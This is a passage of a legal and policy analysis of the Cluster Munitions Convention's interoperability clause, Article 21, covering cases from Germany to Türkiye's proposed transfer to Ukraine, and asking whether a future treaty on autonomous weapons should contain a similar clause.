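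On the broad reading, Germany has a respectable defence under the Convention. Hosting an ally's army is military cooperation, and paragraph 4 only forbids a state party to stockpile or transfer cluster munitions "itself". The Red Cross, by contrast, holds that Article 21 does not excuse a member for letting others stockpile them on its territory. Germany has not made either argument. Its officials' answer avoids the legal question and is hard to reconcile with the duty to discourage use, since a government can hardly object to a shipment it will not acknowledge.

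A similar problem may have arisen in the Czech Republic, another state party. Handicap International cites press reports that Greece, which has not joined the Convention, planned to send cluster munitions to Ukraine through Czech territory. The coalition's researchers could not determine whether the shipment took place.

### Türkiye's proposed transfer to Ukraine

The largest test so far came in August 2026, when the US State Department notified Congress that Türkiye wanted to pass old cluster munitions to Ukraine. Türkiye had made some of them under American licences, so it needed Washington's permission. None of the three countries belongs to the Convention. The package was worth $256 million and included all twelve of Türkiye's M270 rocket launchers. Human Rights Watch (2026) itemised the munitions:

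| Munition | Quantity | Submunitions in each | Total submunitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| M39 ATACMS missile | 70 | 950 | 66,500 |
| M26 rocket | 2,524 | 644 | 1,625,456 |
| M509A1 203mm shell | 47,000 | 180 | 8,460,000 |

The total is just over ten million submunitions, more than four-fifths of them in shells that the US Army withdrew in 1994 along with the howitzers that fired them. Türkiye said it wanted to reduce its old stocks and spend the money on modernisation. Ukraine wanted more firepower against the Russian invasion, and the State Department pointed out that Ukraine already had munitions of essentially the same kind.

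The plan contradicted Türkiye's assurances. According to Bianet, a Turkish news site, Turkish diplomats told the Convention's members in 2023 that Türkiye had not transferred cluster munitions since 2005 and did not intend to, and repeated this in September 2024. Russia demanded an explanation and warned of "serious damage" to its relations with Ankara and Washington.

The State Department was "prepared to authorize" the transfer, but Congress could still block it. American budget law has also restricted the export of cluster munitions since 2009. President Biden bypassed the restriction for at least seven transfers to Ukraine, and Human Rights Watch did not know whether President Trump had done the same for this one. Nobody had reported a delivery by 8 September, when Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) still described the transfer as planned.

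The Convention is relevant to the case because one of the intermediaries may be from Bulgaria, a state party that finished destroying its own cluster munitions in 2023. A footnote in Handicap International's summary lists Turkish, Bulgarian and American companies as intermediaries. Bianet names the companies as Türkiye's state-owned MKE, Pansophico and Patriot Defense Group, but describes the last two as American. If the footnote is right, one of those two is Bulgarian. Neither account includes a response from the Bulgarian government or explains what the Bulgarian company would do as an intermediary.

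A company might try to rely on Article 21 to cover Bulgaria's part in the sale, because paragraph 3 protects a state party's "nationals" as well as its soldiers. The company would first have to show that arranging a sale of surplus shells counts as "military cooperation and operations". It could argue that the sale qualifies because it would arm a country at war with the approval of the governments concerned. But the negotiators wrote the clause for soldiers who feared prosecution over what an ally did beside them, and a commercial intermediary doesn't face that risk because it can decline the contract.

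Whether the sale is lawful then depends largely on the company's role. If it buys the munitions to resell them, it acquires cluster munitions, which paragraph 4 rules out even on the broad reading. Article 9 would oblige Bulgaria to prevent and punish the purchase, because the ban extends to people and companies under its jurisdiction. If the company only brokers or ships the goods, it is assisting others, and the broad reading might excuse that if the sale counts as military cooperation. If Bulgaria licensed the export or brokering, the state would be assisting as well. Bulgaria also lies on the overland route from Türkiye to Ukraine, so it might also have to decide whether the convention allows transit. On the narrow reading, all of these activities are unlawful.

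### The duty to discourage

Paragraph 2 requires states to notify their partners and to discourage the use of cluster munitions, but governments seldom publish evidence of how they do this. New Zealand had to release some of its evidence after Andrew Ecclestone, a member of the public, filed a freedom of information request asking what it had told Russia, Belarus, Iran, Ukraine and the United States.

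The reply came from the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade (2024) in December of that year:

- **Ukraine:** New Zealand had notified the government of its obligations, but the ministry withheld the correspondence.
- **United States:** besides the exchanges in the partly censored papers it released, the ministry had "a recollection" that someone raised the subject in December 2022. It had no formal record of this.
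- **Russia, Belarus and Iran:** New Zealand had not contacted them directly. The ministry pointed out that the UN Secretary-General had informed all member states when New Zealand ratified in 2009.

The ministry can partly defend this, because the duty to notify covers only states with which New Zealand might cooperate militarily, and Russia, Belarus and Iran are hardly among them. But the duty to discourage use applies to states not party in general, and Russia was using the weapon extensively. A circular about a ratification twelve years before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine is a weak attempt to discourage that use. New Zealand could make a better case by citing its public statements. In September 2024, for example, it told the Convention's annual meeting that American transfers to Ukraine would have consequences "for years to come".

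The ministry also disclosed that between October 2020 and September 2024 it had sought internal legal advice on these obligations only once, in November 2023, four months after the United States announced its first transfer to Ukraine. If a country that helped lead the Oslo Process and adopted the narrow reading kept such sparse records, there is little reason to expect better records from other states.

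The British record is even harder to check. When a peer asked during the Lords exchange whether the government had made formal representations to its closest allies, the minister replied, "Absolutely; we are committed to it," but named no ally and gave no date.

By the coalition's count, leaders from more than twenty countries, nearly all of them members of the Convention, expressed concern about the transfers to Ukraine. American policy did not visibly change, and the United States announced at least six more transfers after the first. Paragraph 2 requires only best efforts, so the continued transfers do not put anyone in breach of it, but they suggest that the duty achieves little when an ally has decided it needs the weapon.

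### The Vientiane conference

The Convention's members held their third review conference in Vientiane, Laos, on 14–18 September 2026. In July, the conference's presidency had circulated a draft declaration, *CCM Political Declaration, at the occasion of the Third Review Conference* (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026). The draft does not name Article 21, and it repeats the ban on assistance with no exception for joint operations. Under the draft, states parties would also discourage the development, production, stockpiling and transfer of cluster munitions "in every possible way", whereas Article 21 requires them to discourage only use.

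The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Draft Vientiane Capital Action Plan on the implementation of the CCM, 2027-2031* (2026) repeats this wider wording. It would also count how many members report that they have notified states not party of their obligations, so the public could check on that duty without a freedom of information request. But the plan is not legally binding, and its actions on discouraging use and gaining new members do not address the dispute about assistance.

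The conference did agree on an action plan, as CEOBS's *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026) reports. It also condemned any use of cluster munitions by any party, according to a Cambodian official quoted in Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026). Members can easily agree on that wording because both readings of Article 21 allow a government to condemn an ally's use of the weapon, though only the narrow reading requires the government to stop helping with that use.

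### The overall record

Human Rights Watch knows of no confirmed use of cluster munitions by a state party since governments adopted the Convention in 2008. Little of this good record is due to Article 21, because Article 1 bans use on either reading of Article 21.

The record may not last. In May 2026 cluster munitions were used in northern Mali. Mali is a state party, and its army fights alongside Africa Corps, a Russian force. Investigators have not established who was responsible. Mine Action Review, which monitors clearance work, thinks Africa Corps may have supplied the weapons. It argues that a state is responsible for the foreign forces it contracts, so Mali would have broken the Convention even if Russian personnel fired them.

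Mali could reply that Article 21 permits cooperation with states not party. The negotiators had the United States in mind, but the clause applies equally to an ally of Russia. This defence would fail if Africa Corps was acting for Mali, because Mali would then have used the weapons "itself". If Africa Corps was acting for Moscow, Mali would have much the same defence as a British or Canadian commander.

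Otherwise, the situation for which the allies wanted Article 21 has hardly arisen. No one has verified any American use of cluster munitions since the Convention took effect in August 2010, although there were unverified reports of use in Iran by Israel, the United States or both during the year to mid-2026. The British minister's assurance that the arrangements work in combat is therefore little evidence of how they would work for a soldier who has to plan an American cluster strike or supply its coordinates. The disputes have instead been over depots, convoys and sales, where the clause works badly.

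Lithuania became the first country to leave the Convention when its withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. Mines Action Canada reports that Lithuania cited national security amid rising regional tensions. Lithuania had been among the states that wanted to settle interoperability at Dublin. Article 21 already allowed it to fight beside American forces, but no interoperability clause could have allowed it to have cluster munitions of its own.

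American opposition has also hardened. In December 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the annual UN resolution supporting the Convention. Russia cast the only other vote against, while 138 states voted in favour and 35 abstained. Three months earlier Israel had signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States. The United States, the most important ally outside the Convention, is now further from joining, although Canadian officials had described Article 21 as a transitional measure that would matter less as allies joined.

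The best argument for the clause is that it allowed more states to join. Members have destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions containing 179 million submunitions. If Canada and eleven other states could not have joined without an interoperability clause, as Canadian officials maintained, then Article 21 deserves some credit for whatever those states destroyed and for the weapons they have since done without. The claim is plausible for Britain, which held out over American bases until the last days of the Dublin negotiations. It is difficult to test for the rest, and most of the same allies had joined the Mine Ban Treaty, which has no such clause.

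## Should a treaty on autonomous weapons have such a clause?

A treaty on autonomous weapons could put American allies in the same position as in 2008, facing a ban that the United States rejects. Whether the treaty needs a clause like Article 21 depends on what it prohibits and which states do not join.

Some autonomous weapon systems, which select and engage their own targets once activated, are decades old. The New Zealand Defence Force (2025) said in June 2025 that its only such system was the Phalanx gun, which ships use to shoot down incoming missiles. Newer systems include armed drones that can find and strike targets by themselves. Activists say these drones have already been used in some conflicts, though not widely, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

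Many governments that want a treaty favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Bonnie Docherty describes the usual version in Just Security (2023). It would prohibit weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, and require such control over all the others. People would have to be able to understand and predict what the system does, and to limit where and for how long it operates. Campaigners, the Red Cross (ICRC) and some governments would also prohibit weapons that target people.

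### Where the talks stand

States have discussed autonomous weapons in the CCW for more than a decade. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to draft "elements of an instrument" by consensus. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the group's draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. France, Germany and twelve other NATO members were among the 42, but Britain was not. Automated Decision Research counted 76 states that had taken this position a year later (*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Seventy of them belong to the CCW, a majority of its 128 parties.

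The experts adopted their final report in September 2026. Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress they had made but was a good enough basis for negotiations. The CCW's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, had to decide whether to start negotiations, as Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed. Farge (2026) reported for Reuters, in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed.

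*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) describes how the mandate was cut back on the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. At about two in the morning, the text still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. States now have until 2028 to elaborate an instrument by consensus, and they have not decided whether it will be binding.

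Supporters of a treaty have other routes. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) points out that a majority of the CCW's parties can call a negotiating conference under its Article 8. Docherty suggests an independent process like the one that began in Oslo, or the UN General Assembly. An interoperability clause matters most on these routes. The United States can block any text it dislikes in the CCW, so its allies are unlikely to face a treaty written against its wishes there, but they probably would if the treaty were negotiated elsewhere.

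### Who cites Article 21

Explicit references to Article 21 appear to be rare in this debate. Docherty wrote about the clause in 2009, but the 2023 article does not discuss it and mentions the ban on assistance only in passing. The article instead treats the Convention as a model for how to negotiate a treaty. It recommends that states agree on a goal at the start, set a deadline, allow voting, and admit survivors and campaigners.

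Such a clause would qualify a ban on assistance, which does not yet exist for autonomous weapons. The experts' draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contains neither a ban on assistance nor a rule on joint operations. Under the draft, states are to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that they cannot use lawfully, which concerns their own conduct. Another provision, closer to a ban on assistance, requires states to prevent and suppress violations of international law "by persons or on territory under their jurisdiction", which could cover an unlawful attack that an ally launches from a base on a member's soil.

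The campaigners have not asked for a ban on assistance either. In its August 2026 brief, Stop Killer Robots called for a prohibition on weapons that target people and did not raise joint operations. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed the same prohibition and a rule limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

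Neither omission matters much as long as the draft mostly restates the law of armed conflict, which already binds the United States. A state that knowingly helps an ally carry out an unlawful attack may be complicit whatever the new treaty's terms.

The ICRC's additions would change this. If a treaty prohibited autonomous attacks on people, the United States could lawfully carry out some attacks that its allies had renounced. Under the general rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is complicit only when the state it helps is breaking international law, so only an express ban on assistance would stop a member from helping with those attacks. A stronger treaty would need such a ban more, but American allies would also be more likely to demand an exception.

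### New Zealand's position

New Zealand wants a binding treaty and says it can keep its military partnerships. In the Cabinet's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), ministers agreed to seek a ban on autonomous weapons that are not predictable or controllable enough to meet legal or ethical requirements, and controls on other autonomous weapons. The minute also noted that New Zealand's "close military partners" were actively pursuing such weapons. When the disarmament minister, Phil Twyford, announced the policy, he said it was consistent with "maintaining interoperability with key defence partners", according to Inside Government. The Cabinet reaffirmed the position in 2024.

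The minister did not explain how the two aims fit together. New Zealand has no plans to buy lethal autonomous weapons, according to the defence minister's speaking notes (reported by the broadcaster RNZ, 2025), so the difficulty is what its forces do for others. According to a defence briefing that RNZ (2026) obtained, algorithms are expected to "detect, classify, and prioritise targets at machine speeds" while people verify and authorise. Closer integration with partners is also expected, perhaps through new data-sharing arrangements.

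In 2025 a member of the public asked what safeguards stop New Zealand's information from reaching lethal autonomous weapons. The New Zealand Defence Force (2025) did not name any in its September reply. It said that its personnel communicate over American networks when they operate alongside US forces, and that the United States governs partners' access. National caveats guide what New Zealanders do in multinational missions, but the force does not publish them. The caveats may well restrict the use of data, but outsiders cannot check.

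New Zealand's claim is plausible for now because no treaty yet forbids it to help anyone with autonomous weapons. The claim also has a precedent in New Zealand's own law on cluster munitions, which follows the narrow reading. A less comfortable precedent dates from 1986, when the United States suspended its security commitments to New Zealand in a dispute over port visits by ships that might carry nuclear weapons.

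### The argument for copying the clause

Because so few people have argued about Article 21 in this setting, the case for copying it has to be adapted from the case that Canada and other allies made over cluster munitions. It has four premises:

1. The United States will stay outside a binding treaty.
2. Its allies will join only if they can go on fighting beside American forces.
3. A clause like Article 21 would give them enough protection.
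4. Once they are inside, the norm will spread to the United States.

The first premise is well supported. The United States opposed binding rules in November 2026, and in 2023, when it had a different president, Docherty listed it among the governments that preferred voluntary measures.

The second has weaker support, since most of these allies joined the Mine Ban Treaty without any such clause. A defender can reply that mines were marginal to alliance operations, unlike networks for finding targets. The fourteen NATO members that backed negotiations in 2025 don't settle the point, because the draft they backed would not have restricted what they do for an ally.

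The third premise holds only for governments whose main worry is legal risk in joint operations. Docherty's list also included Britain, Australia and South Korea. If these governments oppose binding rules because they want to be free to develop their own autonomous weapons, a clause about allies will not persuade them to join. Article 21 did not stop Lithuania from leaving the cluster munitions treaty.

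Docherty credited the stigma around cluster munitions with pressing some states outside the Convention to stop using them, and noted that the United States had used them only once since 2003, in Yemen. The article also said that NATO states had rejected Ukraine's requests for the weapon. Less than two months later, the United States announced its first transfer to Ukraine. The norm against cluster munitions may have restrained American use, but it did not stop the United States from supplying them when an ally urgently asked. It is also unclear how much of the restraint came from allies who joined the Convention because of Article 21.

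### The argument against

Opponents can argue that with such a clause, a country could renounce autonomous weapons and still operate a large part of one. An autonomous weapon depends throughout its operation on sensors, communications and software, any of which a partner might provide, whereas a cluster shell does its damage whoever supplied the coordinates.

On the broad reading of Article 21, the clause would let members do this. No state has to adopt that reading, but Britain, Canada and Australia have adopted it for cluster munitions, and they are among the countries most likely to share targeting networks with the United States. Copying the wording would bring a disagreement that eighteen years of practice have not resolved into a field where help between allies matters more.

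The last premise is that such help weakens the treaty, because members keep the military benefit of a weapon they have condemned and their ally has less reason to give it up. The United States would probably build these weapons even without New Zealand's help and would hardly miss its data. A refusal would matter more if it came from a country whose territory holds a radar that the Americans cannot easily replace, or from several allies together.

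A better reply is that a partner can press for tighter limits on how the weapon operates, such as a smaller area or a shorter mission, only while it remains in the operation. This would be a good reason to tolerate some assistance if governments could show that they use this influence. Their thin records of discouraging cluster munitions give little reason for confidence that they do.

### The nuclear ban treaty

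The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in 2017, bans assistance in much the same words as the Cluster Munitions Convention but has no clause like Article 21. No NATO member has joined it, which seems at first to support the allies' position.

The lack of a clause like Article 21 is a poor explanation for why NATO members have not joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. NATO relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence, so its members have not renounced them as Canada renounced cluster bombs. The treaty also prohibits threats to use nuclear weapons, and it prohibits a member from letting another country station them on its territory, as several European allies do. Permission to take part in joint operations would have solved neither problem. A clause broad enough to solve both would have let members host nuclear weapons and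 rely on them for defence, so the treaty would have changed little for those members.

Some countries with close ties to the United States have joined the nuclear ban even though it lacks such a clause, including New Zealand and two American treaty allies, the Philippines and Thailand. The Mine Ban Treaty also lacks one, and most of NATO joined it. Allies' willingness to join seems to depend on how much their alliance relies on the weapon.

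How much allies would depend on the prohibited weapons would vary with the treaty's scope. If a treaty prohibits only weapons that nobody can predict or control, allies have little reason to depend on them. If it also prohibits autonomous attacks on people, and American infantry tactics come to rely on such attacks, the allies' position will be closer to the nuclear case.

### An illustration: one drone, two settings

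In a hypothetical case, a state party to a treaty that prohibits autonomous attacks on people is defending a stretch of coast with an ally. The state party's radars and cameras track enemy soldiers and send their positions to a shared network. The ally's armed drones use data from that network and have two settings. Either an operator approves each target, or the drone attacks anyone inside a set area who matches a target profile.

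One night the enemy jams the link between the drones and their operators, and the ally's commander switches to the second setting. The drones are now doing what the treaty forbids its members to do. The drones and their explosives have not changed, and the state party's sensors still send the same data in the same format.

Article 21 was written for a weapon that people can see and count, and its tests do not suit autonomous weapons. Its rule on express requests depends on who controls the choice of munitions. But the same drone can attack with or without human approval, so an officer who expressly asked for attacks without approval would not be choosing a munition. A drafter could replace "choice of munitions" with "mode of operation". Even then, an officer could request that mode without naming it, by insisting that the drones hit a target within five seconds, too fast for anyone to approve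 the strike.

Foreign stockpiling on a state party's territory raises a similar difficulty. An inspector can find cluster shells in a depot, as journalists did in Germany, but a drone in a hangar is not yet set to either human-controlled or autonomous mode. An update sent from abroad could add the autonomous mode overnight.

It is also harder to say who knows what. The analyst who monitors the radar feed does not know which setting the drones are in, so Ireland's exemption for inadvertent help would cover the analyst. The analyst's government knows that the ally has the second setting and sometimes uses it. The government connected the sensors deliberately, although it had no particular strike in mind. In earlier coalitions, a partner could hold up a "red card" against a target because planners had discussed the target beforehand, but in this case there is no such discussion.

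A copied clause might protect the state party less than its lawyers expect. The December 2025 draft defines an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. The campaign group Article 36 (2025) had warned that an earlier wording could suggest the whole system must be in one physical unit, when in practice its functions may be dispersed. If the radar is one of the components, the state party is arguably operating part of the weapon. Article 21 forbids a member to use the banned weapon "itself", so this would be unlawful even on the broad reading.

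Real systems will also have more than two settings. An operator who approves a target every three seconds exercises little judgement. A drone that runs unattended for ten minutes over an empty stretch of sea may still be under adequate control. Under the December draft, whether control is adequate depends partly on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The state party would need these details for each mission to know whether it was helping with a prohibited attack.

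The state party could instead attach conditions to its data. The two governments might agree that the ally's software will not use the state party's feed in the second setting, and that the state party may inspect the logs afterwards. This would be the equivalent of a national caveat, enforced by software. The restriction would work only if the ally, which runs the network, agreed to build it into the software.

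### Possible wordings

Leaving out the clause can mean two quite different things, depending on whether the treaty bans assistance.

| Wording | Knowingly supplying data for a prohibited attack | Supplying a shared network without that knowledge | Likely appeal to American allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban on assistance and no clause | Lawful, unless the attack breaks other law | Lawful | High |
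| Ban on assistance, no clause | Unlawful | Uncertain | Low to moderate |
| Ban on assistance and a copy of Article 21 | Disputed | Lawful | High |
| Ban on assistance and a clause that preserves it | Unlawful | Lawful | Moderate |

The first wording follows the CCW draft. It would be the easiest to negotiate, but it would let a member do almost anything for an ally except use, make or supply the weapon. The second follows the Mine Ban Treaty. It states the principle most clearly and leaves governments to work out what "assist" means, which they did reasonably well for mines. That would be harder with shared networks, because nearly every sensor contributes something to nearly every strike.

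Copying Article 21 into a treaty on autonomous weapons would carry over the dispute about what the article allows, as well as a test based on the choice of munitions, which does not fit autonomous weapons. But its duties to notify allies and discourage use are worth keeping.

The last wording could be short:

> A State Party may take part in military operations with a state not party. This does not permit it to knowingly assist, encourage or induce any act that this treaty prohibits to a State Party.

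New Zealand's law on cluster munitions works in roughly this way, and Norway wanted something similar at Dublin. Such a clause would protect the analyst at the radar and forbid the officer to ask for the second setting. Its main weakness is the word "knowingly", because a government could avoid liability by never asking how its ally uses the data. The treaty could prevent this by requiring a member to agree conditions with the ally before connecting its sensors, and to suspend the feed if it learns that the ally has broken them.

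The allies rejected Norway's version in 2008 and might reject this one. But they would have less reason to if the treaty followed the two-tier approach. The Cluster Munitions Convention prohibits every weapon that meets its definition, whereas a two-tier treaty would leave many autonomous weapons lawful, including defensive guns like the Phalanx. Members could freely help an ally use these lawful weapons.

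That depends on whether the treaty's ban on assistance covers breaches of its regulations or only the weapons it prohibits, a choice the drafters of Article 21 never had to make. An ally outside the treaty has no duty to follow its rules on testing or training, and might field a perfectly controllable weapon without the required tests. If the ban also covered breaches of the regulations, members would have to audit their ally's weapons before sharing radar data, and few American allies would sign. If it covered only prohibited weapons, members could help with the others, and could be asked under the treaty to press the ally to adopt the same tests.
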